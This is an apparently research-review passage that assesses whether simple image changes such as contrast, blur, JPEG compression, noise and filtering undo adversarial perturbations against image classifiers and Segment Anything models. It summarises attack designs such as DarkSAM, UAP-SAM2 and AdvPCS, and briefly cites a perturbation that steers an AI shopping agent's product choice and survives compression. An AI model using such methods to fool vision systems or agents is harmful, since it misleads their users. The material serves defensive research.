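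JPEG compression converts small blocks of the image into frequency components and rounds each component, usually more coarsely at high frequencies. *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation* (2025) notes that resizing also mainly affects the higher frequencies.

Noise adds random variation at all frequencies and leaves the perturbation in place. At level 1, yamle's Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of about 20/255, twice the size of a 10/255 perturbation. But random changes mostly cancel out in a weighted sum, and *w·δ* in the linear example would still be −3. Noise can break an attack only through the non-linear parts of a network, for example by switching units on or off.

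How well blur and JPEG work depends on which frequencies contain most of the perturbation, and the evidence on this is mixed. Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, compared clean and attacked images across several models, attacks and budgets. They found that the damage tended to increase with frequency and that the strength of the low-frequency components hardly changed. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations were spread fairly evenly over all frequencies when the target was an ordinary classifier, but concentrated in the low frequencies when it had been trained on attacked images. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) concludes that adversarial examples are neither a high-frequency nor a low-frequency phenomenon, and *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by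 Frequency* (2024) found significant perturbations in the finer parts of the low-frequency bands.

Photos contain little high-frequency content, so a perturbation spread evenly over all frequencies changes the fine detail by a much larger proportion than the coarse structure. A blur would remove the fine part of such a perturbation and leave the coarse part, which may still fool the model, depending on the model and the attack. Yin and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier was sensitive to disturbances at all but the lowest frequencies, so they expected an attacker who searched for low-frequency perturbations to find them easily. They therefore did not expect JPEG compression to withstand a worst-case attack.

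Their results also suggest that contrast reduction works poorly alongside some other defences. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with a filter that removed high frequencies averaged 69% accuracy on contrast-corrupted images, compared with 82% for an ordinary classifier. They also cite an earlier experiment in which training on attacked images cut accuracy at the most severe contrast level from 85.66% to 55.29%. Both methods make a network rely more on coarse structure, which low contrast weakens as well as fine detail.

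### The order of attack and contrast change matters

In all the calculations so far, the attacker acts first and the defender then lowers the contrast. If the defender lowers the contrast first, the attacker can use the full budget on the faded image. In the linear example with *c* = 0.4, the score is 0.4 × 2 − 3 + 0.1 = −2.1, compared with −0.3 when the attack comes first. Lowering the contrast shrinks an edge of 30 grey levels to 12, but a perturbation of 10 added afterwards stays at 10.

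Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested this order. They made copies of five image datasets at half, normal and double contrast, trained a new network on each copy, and attacked each network with four methods at budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. On clean images of MNIST's handwritten digits, the three networks were about equally accurate, at 97.97%, 98.34% and 98.44%. Under attack at 2/255, the half-contrast network was about 7 to 8 percentage points less accurate than the others. With the fast gradient sign method, the gap grew to 33 points at 16/255.

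Higher contrast mostly helped on CIFAR-10 as well, although in several cases at 16/255 the double-contrast network did worse than the normal one. On ImageNet without any other defence, the attacks cut accuracy below 5% at every contrast setting, so Pan and Zufelt drew no conclusion. When they put JPEG compression in front of the ImageNet networks, normal contrast gave the worst results against two of the attacks, so the pattern doesn't always hold.

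Pan and Zufelt suggest that higher contrast makes edges and other useful features easier to recognise. The linear example gives a more specific explanation. A network trained on half-contrast images can compensate by doubling its weights, but this also doubles the perturbation's effect. The score before the bias becomes 2*w*·(0.5*x* + *δ*) = *w·x* + 2*w·δ*, or 2 − 6 = −4. For such a network, halving the contrast before the attack has the same effect as doubling the attacker's budget.

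A preprocessing defence receives the image after the attack, so doubling the contrast would double the perturbation too, except where pixel values reach black or white. The results above therefore do not show that such a defence should raise contrast instead of lowering it.

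## Which image changes remove perturbations aimed at ordinary classifiers?

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues tested whether five image changes could undo attacks on Inception v3, an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Changing the brightness or contrast undid few of the attacks, while blurring, adding noise and JPEG compression could undo most of those made in many small steps. The attacker had full access to the model but did not account for the image changes.

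### The destruction rate

Kurakin and colleagues attacked the same 1,000 ImageNet photos with three methods, at a budget of 16/255:

- The fast method is the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step.
- The basic iterative method takes 20 steps of one grey level each.
- The least-likely-class method also takes 20 steps, but towards the class that the model considers least likely for the clean photo. It causes more dramatic errors, such as labelling a dog as an airplane.

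They then altered the attacked photos and calculated a destruction rate for each change. Let *C* be 1 if the model classifies an image correctly and 0 if it doesn't. For a clean image *x*, its attacked version *x′* and an image change *T*, the destruction rate is

*d* = Σ *C*(*x*) × (1 − *C*(*x′*)) × *C*(*T*(*x′*)) / Σ *C*(*x*) × (1 − *C*(*x′*)),

with both sums taken over all the images. The bottom line counts the successful attacks, where the model was right about the clean image and wrong about the attacked one. The top line counts those that the model gets right again after the change. If an attack succeeds on 600 photos and a blur restores the correct label on 120 of them, the destruction rate is 20%.

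Brightness and contrast changes destroyed fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative examples, and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80–90% of the examples made with iterative methods, but none destroyed every example. The low rates for brightness and contrast make sense because both affect the picture and the perturbation in much the same way. Noise probably broke these attacks through the non-linear parts of Inception v3.

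The destruction rate doesn't count clean images that the model misclassifies because of the change. A blur that restored the correct label for 80% of attacked photos would still be a poor defence if it made the model misclassify 30% of clean ones, because most systems receive far more clean images than attacked ones. In this experiment, Kurakin and colleagues applied the changes only to attacked images, so the results don't show how much accuracy a defender would lose on clean ones.

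### Printing and photographing the images

Kurakin and colleagues did measure all four scores in a second experiment. They printed clean and attacked images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor light, and automatically cropped each image from its photo. This process changes brightness, contrast, sharpness and alignment together. They deliberately let the lighting, angle and distance vary a little between photos.

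The table gives the results at a budget of 16/255. Each row comes from a different random sample of 102 images, so the clean scores differ too.

| Attack | Clean, digital | Attacked, digital | Clean, photographed | Attacked, photographed | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 85.3% | 36.3% | 79.8% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 81.4% | 28.4% | 72.9% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least likely class | 79.4% | 1.0% | 71.1% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

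Photographing the images undid most of the damage from the least-likely-class attack. The model classified 60.0% of the attacked photographs correctly, compared with 71.1% of the clean ones. Photographing did almost nothing against the fast attack, where accuracy on attacked images stayed at about 36%. The fast attack's destruction rate of 12.5% therefore overstates the benefit. That rate counts the attacked images that the model classified correctly only after they were photographed, but it leaves out those that the model got wrong only after they were photographed, and there must have been roughly as many of these.

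Smaller perturbations were easier to destroy. At a budget of 2/255, the destruction rate for the fast method rose to 61.1%. But size can't explain the differences between the three methods, because all three had the same budget. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that the iterative methods produce subtler perturbations, which printing and photographing are more likely to disrupt.

Kurakin and colleagues found some support for this in images that the model classified correctly when clean and misclassified with at least 80% confidence when attacked. The destruction rate for these images was only 5.1% with the fast method, but 60.0% with the basic iterative method and 87.5% with the least-likely-class method. The researchers concluded that iterative methods often achieve high confidence through fine adjustments that don't survive being photographed.

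Another possible explanation for some of the extra recovery is that the chosen images were easier to recognise. In the basic iterative test, the model classified 93.3% of the clean photographs correctly, compared with 72.9% in the random sample.

*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives better evidence that fine-tuned perturbations are fragile. It describes attacks whose perturbations withstand Gaussian noise. These perturbations also had much lower destruction rates than ordinary ones under rotation, blur and JPEG compression, even though the attacks were not designed for those changes.

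In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the photograph experiment with ballot papers. They trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble, then printed and scanned empty bubbles with perturbations meant to make them count as filled. Printing and scanning drastically weakened the attacks, but some still worked often enough to change the result of a close race. They point out that even a 5% success rate can be enough for that, so a defence with a high destruction rate may still fail where a few errors matter.

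### Later tests of brightness and contrast

Brightness and contrast have received less attention since then than blur and JPEG compression. One small test gave much more encouraging results than those from 2016. In the blog post *Experiment 18*, dlfelps (2024) attacked a ResNet-18 that identifies bird species and counted how often an image change altered the predicted label. None of the changes below altered the label of any clean image in the test.

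| Attack | Labels altered by a brightness change | Labels altered by a contrast change |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 72% (factor 1.75) | 55% (factor 1.5) |
| Carlini–Wagner, few pixels changed | 44% (factor 1.6) | 18% (factor 0.75) |
| Carlini–Wagner, largest change kept small | 9% (factor 1.75) | 6% (factor 1.5) |

Projected gradient descent is much like the basic iterative method but starts from a random point within the budget. The Carlini–Wagner attacks search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.

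These figures count altered labels, which may still be wrong, so they are not destruction rates. The samples were small, at around 100 images, and dlfelps reported only the strength that worked best for each attack, which makes the results look better than they would on new images. Even so, 72% is hard to reconcile with a general rule that attacks survive brightness changes. The gap between 72% and 9% on the same classifier suggests the type of attack matters a great deal. Two of the three contrast results come from raising the contrast, which is not part of the ImageNet-C scale.

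### Blur, noise and JPEG are less reliable than they first looked

The 80–90% destruction rates were the highest that Kurakin and colleagues saw for blur, noise and JPEG compression, and later results for JPEG vary widely. *RAID* (2025) tested attacks on detectors of AI-generated images at a budget of 16/255. After fairly strong compression (quality 75 out of 100), the attacks still succeeded 55.6–83.2% of the time on detectors built from convolutional networks. On detectors built on CLIP, compression lowered the attacks' success rate from 86.5–97.6% to 45.2–67.2%. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) compared attacks that don't need access to the model's internals. Very few perturbations from the SimBA attack survived JPEG compression, but most from the ECLIPSE attack did.

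An attacker can also prepare for JPEG compression. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) perturbs a product photo, within a budget of 8/255, to get an AI agent browsing an online shop to choose that product from five. The perturbation raised the average selection rate from 20.7% to 83.7%. JPEG compression and Gaussian blur made the attack much less successful, but including JPEG compression when optimising the perturbation recovered much of the lost success.

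*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that light compression or blur slightly improved detectors' performance under attack, but at higher strengths the damage to the image outweighed this benefit. A test at a single strength could therefore miss the best setting.

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, tested whether noise and bilateral filtering work better together. A bilateral filter averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, which smooths flat areas but keeps edges sharp. The team trained a separate network on CIFAR-10 for each kind of preprocessing and attacked it with perturbations of up to about 8/255. The last column shows results for an attack that averages over several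 random draws of the noise.

| Preprocessing | Clean images | Fast attack | Iterative attack | Iterative attack, averaged over noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Bilateral filter | 69.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| JPEG | 70.0% | 12.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 22.8% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then bilateral filter | 67.9% | 33.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |

JPEG compression did almost nothing against the iterative attack, although it had destroyed many iterative examples in 2016. This is probably because Stalder and colleagues built the preprocessing into the network as a layer, so an attack could take it into account. They also used very strong noise, with a standard deviation of about 46/255, and trained the network to handle it. Adding that much noise to an existing classifier's inputs would probably lower its accuracy on clean images far more.

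Against the iterative attack, the filter alone added 0.8 percentage points, the noise alone about 25, and the two together about 36. Stalder and colleagues explain this by the shape of the set of altered images that fool the model. A filter moves an attacked image back towards the clean one, so it fails if a thin strand of this set reaches close to the clean image. Noise easily moves an image out of a thin strand but not out of a large, thick region. An attack that survives both needs a region that is thick and close to the clean image.

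The extra benefit disappeared on Imagenet10, a set of larger photos in ten classes. Against the iterative attack at 4/255, accuracy was 38.2% with noise alone and 37.9% with both. The combination helped networks that had already trained on attacked images. One such network's accuracy rose from 64.40% to 73.08% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Contrast and brightness changes offer neither benefit because they do not smooth out small differences between neighbouring pixels or add randomness.

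### Small networks for edge devices

A filter that works on one classifier may fail on another. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, 2026) compared ResNet50 with MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, two small networks for cameras and other devices with little computing power. The small networks save computation by filtering each internal channel separately before mixing the channels. All attacks used the fast method on 500 images that all three networks classified correctly when clean.

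The first three columns of results show destruction rates at the smallest budget. The last column shows how many clean images EfficientNetB0 still classified correctly after the same filter was applied.

| Filter | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 | EfficientNetB0, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction to 4 bits | 52.2% | 16.3% | 0.2% | 57.0% |
| Blur, then JPEG | 31.2% | 26.0% | 0.0% | 78.8% |
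| Gaussian blur | 29.1% | 17.6% | 0.4% | 63.2% |
| JPEG | 22.1% | 18.3% | 0.6% | 80.4% |
| Median filter | 22.1% | 13.2% | 0.0% | 55.2% |
| Shrinking and enlarging | 15.7% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 73.4% |

The smallest budget was only about 0.13/255. At larger budgets, every filter destroyed less than 9% of the attacks on MobileNetV2. Mukta and colleagues suggest that filtering the channels separately makes the perturbations more consistent and so harder to disrupt, but they haven't tested this.

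The best result, 52.2% for ResNet50, came from reducing each channel to 4 bits, or 16 possible values. Mukta and colleagues don't report how many clean images ResNet50 got right after this reduction. If it lost as many clean images as EfficientNetB0 did, 52.2% would be close to a full recovery. Contrast level 5 leaves fewer than 16 values per channel, so it might also remove perturbations this faint.

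The EfficientNetB0 results need more caution. The measured difference between its clean and attacked images was 4.56 dB at every budget, which corresponds to a typical change of about 150 out of 255 grey levels, and the attack could not have caused this. Mukta and colleagues attribute it to the network's internal scaling of its input. They exclude the network's image-quality scores but keep its destruction rates. If the attacked images reached the network at the wrong scale, no filter could have restored them, and destruction rates near zero would not show whether the filters removed the perturbations.

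### Detecting an attack from unequal reactions

Mukta and colleagues propose using the filters to detect attacks rather than remove perturbations. The 14 filter settings lowered EfficientNetB0's accuracy on clean images by an average of about 23 percentage points, and each setting restored the correct label for fewer than 1% of attacked images. If a filter affects predictions on clean and attacked images differently, a system could detect attacks by comparing the model's predictions on the original image and a filtered copy.

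Their measure of the difference, *δ*, is the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. Suppose the model gives an image an 80% chance of being a cat and a 20% chance of being a dog, and the filter changes these to 30% and 70%. Then *δ* = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The system would reject the image if *δ* exceeded a threshold set using clean images. Feature squeezing, an earlier method by Xu, Evans and Qi, uses the same rule.

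This rule conflicts with the result it is based on. If filters change predictions on clean images but not on attacked ones, *δ* will be larger for the clean images, so the system will reject the clean images. Reversing the rule would not help much. Even the median filter, the most damaging one, left EfficientNetB0's label unchanged on 55.2% of clean images, so a system that rejected every image with an unchanged label would reject more than half of the clean ones.

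It is also unclear whether predictions on attacked images stayed the same. A destruction rate near zero means only that few labels returned to the correct class. Labels could have changed from one wrong class to another, which would make *δ* large. Mukta and colleagues did not report *δ* for clean and attacked images or test how well any threshold separates the two.

Most other evidence suggests that predictions are less stable on attacked images than on clean ones, as feature squeezing assumes. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a growing set of detectors that rely on this difference. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) found the same difference when covering parts of an image with a box. In the bird experiment by dlfelps, rotating the images by 7 degrees changed no labels on clean images. It changed the label on 95% of images attacked with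 projected gradient descent, but on only 18% of those attacked with the version of Carlini–Wagner that keeps the largest pixel change small.

The edge-device results come from three networks and one simple attack, so they can't show which kind of image is generally more stable. Mukta and colleagues also note that an attacker who knows about the defence could avoid detection by keeping *δ* small. Such attackers can also defeat filters meant to remove the perturbation. *GateDrain* (2026) tested filters against attacks that make an edge device send its images to the cloud, and every attack that accounted for the filters raised the share of images sent to the cloud back to at least 99.8%.

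## Do graded corruptions restore segmentation in the Segment Anything models?

Zhou and colleagues found that DarkSAM's attack on SAM still worked after they lowered the contrast or raised the brightness of the attacked images. Either change would do little harm in ordinary use, because SAM segments clean images well even when the change is large. Two other corruptions also failed as defences in later tests on SAM2 and SAM3. All of these tests used universal perturbations, and largely the same researchers ran them.

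### What the corruptions do to clean images

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Segment Anything*, applied the 15 main ImageNet-C corruptions to 11,186 images from SA-1B, the dataset Meta used to train SAM. They placed one point on a randomly chosen object in each image and scored the best of the masks SAM returned. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of SAM*, had SAM outline everything in 100 images from the same dataset. They compared the masks with SAM's masks for the clean images, so an uncorrupted image scores 100% by definition.

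| Level | Contrast, Huang and colleagues | Brightness, Huang and colleagues | Contrast, Qiao and colleagues | Brightness, Qiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.1% | 91.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 90.2% | 90.6% | 88.8% | 94.3% |
| 2 | 89.5% | 89.9% | 86.1% | 90.5% |
| 3 | 87.9% | 88.9% | 82.4% | 87.6% |
| 4 | 83.0% | 87.6% | 75.4% | 84.5% |
| 5 | 74.5% | 86.1% | 67.6% | 81.7% |

The figures cited here from Huang and colleagues are for the object alone. Their headline mIoU averages the object's score with the background's, which makes SAM look more robust than it is. If an object fills 2% of a picture and SAM returns an empty mask, the object scores 0% and the background scores 98%, so the average is 49%.

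Contrast level 1 removes 60% of the contrast but lowers SAM's score by less than one percentage point. At level 3, with a fifth of the contrast left, the drop is about 3 points. Only the last two levels lower the score substantially. Brightness changes lower it by at most 5 points. As with ordinary classifiers, a contrast change does more harm than a brightness change of about the same size. For example, SAM scores 88.9% at brightness level 3 but 74.5% at contrast level 5.

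The scores from Qiao and colleagues fall faster, probably because any change in a mask lowers the score, even if the new mask is just as good. Model size also matters a little. At contrast level 5, the largest version of SAM scored 67.6% and the smallest 63.5%. Scores did not always fall as severity rose. Under elastic distortion, which warps the image, they were 62%, 52% and 81% at levels 1 to 3.

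SAM's scores on SA-1B are probably inflated, since SAM generated the dataset's masks. Huang and colleagues also tested 200 street scenes from KITTI, a self-driving dataset, where SAM scored only 56.9% on clean images. Contrast level 5 reduced this to 50.8%, while the score stayed between 56.7% and 57.1% at every brightness level. The low starting score comes from the dataset and the single-point prompt, and the corruptions added little to the error.

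Blur was the most harmful corruption. Zoom blur, which imitates a camera zooming during the exposure, reduced the object score on SA-1B to 37.6% at level 1. However, the score was 89.0% with the mildest defocus blur and 89.3% with the mildest JPEG compression. A defender could therefore tolerate a little defocus blur or compression as well as a contrast change.

SAM's tolerance of low contrast could also be a disadvantage for a defender, since its mistakes on attacked photos may persist when the contrast is lowered.

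### DarkSAM against contrast and brightness

DarkSAM is a universal perturbation that makes SAM treat objects as background. The attacker has a copy of SAM but doesn't know which images or prompts people will use. To prepare for unknown prompts, Zhou and colleagues gave SAM ten random prompts for each training image and merged the resulting masks into one outline of the image's main objects.

DarkSAM then optimises the perturbation against SAM's pixel scores, pushing the normally positive scores of object pixels towards −1 and the normally negative scores of background pixels towards +1, so that the object disappears from the mask and parts of the background may appear in it.

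A second part of the attack targets fine texture, because earlier research found that SAM relies on texture more than shape. It uses a wavelet transform to split an image into coarse structure and fine detail. The optimisation rewards changes to the fine detail and penalises changes to the coarse structure.

Using the smallest version of SAM and a budget of 10/255, Zhou and colleagues made each perturbation from 100 images and tested it on 2,000 others. On ADE20K, a perturbation made from that dataset's own images lowered the mIoU from 65.39% to 0.43% with point prompts, and from 74.59% to 4.87% with box prompts. Perturbations made from Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, were less effective on ADE20K but still lowered the mIoU to 10.54% with point prompts and 17.39% with box prompts. With point prompts on ADE20K, a larger version of SAM lost 43.51 percentage points, compared with 64.96 for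 the smallest version.

Zhou and colleagues argued that a defender should not change SAM's weights, to avoid damaging what the model had learned. They therefore applied the contrast and brightness functions from the imagecorruptions package to attacked images, and concluded that DarkSAM "effectively withstands such preprocessing-based defenses". They plotted the results in a chart but did not give the severity levels or scores in the text.

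The conclusion is plausible because DarkSAM reduces SAM's score on ADE20K almost to zero, so a large recovery would have been easy to see. The contrast formula also predicts that the defence would fail. But the text doesn't give the scores after corruption, so a reader can't tell from it whether the corruptions recovered nothing or, say, 10 points.

The choice of corruptions also limits the test, because Zhou and colleagues report no test of blur against DarkSAM. DarkSAM is designed to disturb fine detail, so blur would be a more promising defence than a contrast change. The imagecorruptions package includes several kinds of blur, and the mildest defocus blur lowers SAM's score on clean images by only about 2 points.

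Blur might still have failed if much of the perturbation was coarse, because coarse changes survive a mild blur. The attack's objective penalises coarse changes with a weight of 0.1 and rewards fine ones with a weight of 0.001, compared with 1 for the attack on the pixel scores. These terms are on different scales, so the weights don't show how much of the finished perturbation is fine detail.

### Spatter and saturate on SAM2

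SAM2 segments objects in videos. The user marks an object in the first frame, and SAM2 follows it through the rest using a memory of earlier frames. This makes it harder to attack than SAM. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Vanish into Thin Air* that the DarkSAM attack cut SAM's average score on two video datasets by 98.25% of its original value, but cut SAM2's by 22.26%.

The paper's own attack, UAP-SAM2, applies one universal perturbation to every frame of a video, again with a budget of 10/255. Like DarkSAM, it makes objects look like background. It also pushes the embedding of each attacked frame away from that of the clean frame, and makes the embeddings of neighbouring attacked frames differ, so that SAM2's memory becomes misleading. To get a stable clean embedding to push away from, the attack averages the embeddings of randomly altered copies of the clean frame. It doesn't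 apply these random alterations to the attacked frame, so this step doesn't train the perturbation to survive image changes.

The defence test applied the spatter and saturate corruptions at severity levels 0 to 5 to DAVIS, a video dataset. As severity rose, the score on clean videos fell steadily, while the score on attacked videos hardly changed. The text gives no numbers for this result.

UAP-SAM2 left more of the segmentation intact than DarkSAM did. In the main experiments, the smallest SAM2 scored 42.47% on attacked DAVIS videos with point prompts. The same model's average on clean images and videos across all six datasets was above 76%. The attacked score could therefore have risen or fallen considerably.

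It is a little surprising that accuracy on attacked videos didn't fall, since the corruptions made clean videos harder to segment. The corruptions may have weakened the perturbation just enough to make up for the damage to the picture. Or the objects SAM2 could still find under attack may have been easy ones, which it could also find under spatter. Either way, a user would lose accuracy on clean videos without gaining any on attacked ones.

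Spatter and saturate are also odd choices for a defence. Spatter hides parts of the objects that SAM2 is supposed to outline, and leaves the perturbation in place wherever the picture remains visible. In *Red-Teaming Segment Anything Model*, Jankowski, Sobieski and colleagues (2024) tested something similar on the original SAM. They compared its masks for street photos with its masks for the same photos after other researchers had added artificial weather. The average overlap was 0.87 for snow, 0.76 for drops on the windshield alone, and 0.54 for both together. They attribute the harm to the change in texture.

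The two lowest levels of saturate weaken colours, which would remove some of the tint that a perturbation adds, but not its pattern of lighter and darker pixels. The higher levels strengthen both the tint and the colour differences in the picture.

### The same corruptions on SAM3

SAM3 also accepts a short noun phrase as a prompt, such as "yellow bus". It first predicts whether the object is in the image, then outlines every instance. In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) attacked the first step with AdvPCS, a perturbation that lowers SAM3's confidence that the object is present. For each training frame, they tried several text, point and box prompts and optimised against those that made SAM3 most confident, so that the attack would also work with prompts that made it less confident.

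The perturbation was made from SA-CO, a dataset released with SAM3, at a budget of 10/255. On SA-CO videos with text prompts, it lowered SAM3's mIoU from 68.48% to 0.00% and the updated SAM3.1's from 68.73% to 1.32%.

They then tested both models with spatter and saturate at levels 0 to 5, and this time the text gives approximate scores. The mIoU on clean images fell from about 70% to 40%, while the mIoU on attacked images stayed below 15%.

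A score below 15% doesn't rule out a small recovery. The clean score of about 70% matches the results for videos with text prompts, where the attack reduced SAM3's score to zero. If the defence test used the same setting, the corruptions could have restored up to 15 of the roughly 70 points lost, so the recovery fraction (the share of the lost score that a corruption restores) would be about a fifth at most. Even that might not be a true recovery. If a corruption made SAM3 mark the entire frame as the object, it would score 15% on any object that filled 15% of the frame.

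At the strongest corruption level, the gap between scores on clean and attacked images shrank from about 70 points to between 25 and 40, but 30 points of that reduction came from a drop in the clean score. The gap alone therefore makes the corruptions look more effective than they were.

### Pruning and extra prompts

Both later papers also tried model pruning, which removes some of a network's weights, usually to make it smaller and faster. The hope was that a simpler network would be less sensitive to the perturbation.

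Pruning did not restore segmentation. Zhou and colleagues found that removing 40% of SAM2's weights considerably lowered its score on clean DAVIS videos but hardly changed its score on attacked ones. For SAM3 and SAM3.1, removing 60% of the weights lowered the clean score from about 70% to below 5%, while the attacked score stayed close to 0%. Pruning therefore failed in the same way as the corruptions but did more damage, since the strongest corruption still left SAM3 with about 40% on clean images. Pruning is also harder to undo, because a user has to reload the original model to reverse it but can skip a corruption for the next image.

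Users can also add points to the prompt to give the model more information about the object. This improved SAM's masks on clean images but did not protect it against DarkSAM. Extra points helped SAM2 slightly against UAP-SAM2, but the attack still worked.

### Defences against Universal Concept Disruption

Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), a separate group, tried other defences for SAM3 in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*. They used 100 images to build a universal perturbation with a budget of 8/255. The perturbation exploits the way SAM3 scores candidate masks. SAM3 multiplies the probability that a candidate matches the phrase by the probability that what the phrase describes is anywhere in the picture, and keeps the mask if the product is above 0.5. If both probabilities are 0.9, the product is 0.81 and SAM3 keeps the mask. If the attack lowers the second to 0.4, the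 product drops to 0.36 and SAM3 discards the mask, however good its outline.

Wang and colleagues measured the damage by average precision (AP), which is high when a model finds every object and fits a mask closely to each. The attack lowered the average AP over five datasets from 59.43% to 18.73%.

They chose not to test image corruptions, which they said could "reduce clean performance enough to obscure whether the defense is meaningful". This is a fair criticism of strong spatter and saturate, which cost SAM3 about 30 points on clean images. It doesn't apply so well to mild contrast and brightness changes, at least on the original SAM. Reporting the clean score next to the attacked one also removes much of the problem, and Wang and colleagues did this for the defences they tested:

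| Defence | AP, clean images | AP, attacked images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.43% | 18.73% | 40.70 |
| Several phrasings of the prompt | 16.55% | 2.03% | 14.52 |
| Fine-tuned scoring layers | 60.62% | 20.84% | 39.78 |
| Fine-tuned scoring layers, attack retrained | 60.62% | 32.28% | 28.34 |

The first defence prompted SAM3 for the same object with four phrasings, such as "a photo of" the object and "all" of them, and kept masks with a high average score. This harmed segmentation of clean images far more than any level of contrast or brightness change did with the original SAM. The gap between clean and attacked scores shrank by almost two thirds, but the attacked score also fell.

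Fine-tuning did not hurt performance on clean images, but it recovered only about 2 of the 41 points lost. The last row makes the defence look better than it is, because Wang and colleagues retrained the perturbation against the fine-tuned model and the new version was weaker than the old one. An attacker who knew about the defence could have kept the old perturbation, so 20.84% is the more realistic score.

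For videos, they tried discarding any object whose mask or score was unstable from frame to frame. They attacked the first frames of 15-frame clips and measured AP on the clean frames that followed. When they attacked 14 frames and scored the last one, the filter reduced the AP lost to the attack from 10.36 points to 1.11. But the filter lowered AP even on attacked videos, from 43.58% to 37.21%, and on clean videos it lowered AP from 53.94% to 38.32%.

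Another of their experiments is more encouraging for preprocessing. AP on attacked images was 56.73% at a perturbation budget of 4/255, 18.73% at 8/255 and 5.81% at 16/255. Halving the budget from 8/255 to 4/255 removed almost all of the damage, so a preprocessing defence for SAM3 might only need to halve the perturbation, not remove it completely, if it left the picture otherwise unchanged.

A contrast change can't weaken the perturbation more than the picture, because it fades both equally. A mild blur could do so if most of the perturbation were fine detail, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

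### How far to trust the tests

Ziqi Zhou, Yufei Song, Shengshan Hu, Leo Yu Zhang and Dezhong Yao co-wrote all three papers that tested corruptions on attacked images. The purpose of the papers was to introduce strong attacks, and a failed defence helped to show that the attacks were strong. The authors therefore had little reason to look for the corruption, or the level, that would work best against their own perturbation.

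The three papers tested only 4 of the 19 corruptions in the imagecorruptions package: contrast, brightness, spatter and saturate. They did not report results for blur, noise or JPEG compression, which had undone most iterative attacks on Inception v3 in the 2016 experiments. The papers are therefore good evidence that some image changes that take little compute fail, but weak evidence about preprocessing in general. The code for all three attacks is public, so other researchers could run the missing tests.

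Anyone testing graded corruptions on SAM3 will need to check that the attack works. In the AdvPCS paper, Zhou and colleagues adapted UAP-SAM2 to SAM3, and it lowered the average mIoU on images from 81.65% to 11.58%. When Wang and colleagues adapted the same attack to SAM3, it lowered AP only from 59.43% to 56.82%. The difference between the two measures is not enough to explain this gap. Zhou and colleagues used a budget of 10/255 and trained on 1,500 frames for 15 rounds, while Wang and colleagues used 8/255 and 100 images for one round. With an attack as weak as the latter, SAM3 would seem well protected by almost any mild corruption.

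In *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models*, Shen, Li and Wang (2024) built an attack that works when the user clicks anywhere within a chosen region. They listed input transformations among the defences that researchers should investigate, and noted that image preprocessing might change how well their attack works in practice.

### Attacks on single images

Perturbations made for one image are more likely to be fragile than universal ones, so corruptions would have a better chance of restoring segmentation. Huang and colleagues attacked SAM with ten steps of projected gradient descent per image. The object score on SA-1B fell from 91.1% to 41.9% at a budget of 2/255 and to 23.5% at 8/255. The one-step fast gradient sign method was much weaker, with a score of 65.1% at 8/255. Qiao and colleagues used 20 steps and tried to erase the mask. The overlap with SAM's original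 mask was 17.2% at 1/255 and 1.7% at 8/255.

Neither group corrupted the attacked images, but their separate measurements of attacks and corruptions show how much a defender could gain. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, SAM scored 90.2% on clean images at contrast level 1. If that corruption fully removed the effect of the ten-step attack at 8/255, the attacked score would rise from 23.5% to about 90%. Given the formulas, such a large recovery is unlikely for contrast but more plausible for mild blur or JPEG compression, which would lower SAM's score on clean images by about 2 points.

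Some evidence suggests that attacks on single images are narrowly tuned. *Robust SAM* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that projected gradient descent could spoil the mask for a point prompt without spoiling the mask for a box prompt on the same image. This shows that the attack is sensitive to the prompt, not that it is sensitive to changes in the pixels, so a contrast change might still have no effect. The paper also presents an attack that works with both kinds of prompt. It sets each channel of SAM's image embedding to zero in turn, finds the channels that matter most for both points and boxes, and perturbs the image to disrupt them.

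Long and colleagues change the model instead of the image. They write the roughly 600,000 weights in the last layers of SAM's image encoder as a product of three matrices, *UPVᵀ*, where *U* and *V* define a set of patterns and the diagonal matrix *P* sets the strength of each one. They train only the 512 adjustable numbers in *P* to give correct masks for attacked images. Because the patterns stay the same, SAM keeps most of its original ability. They report that this improved mIoU by at least 15% against various attacks. The training takes more work than changing an image's contrast, but it adjusts only about one in 180,000 of SAM's parameters.

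## Do simple image changes restore zero-shot classification in CLIP?

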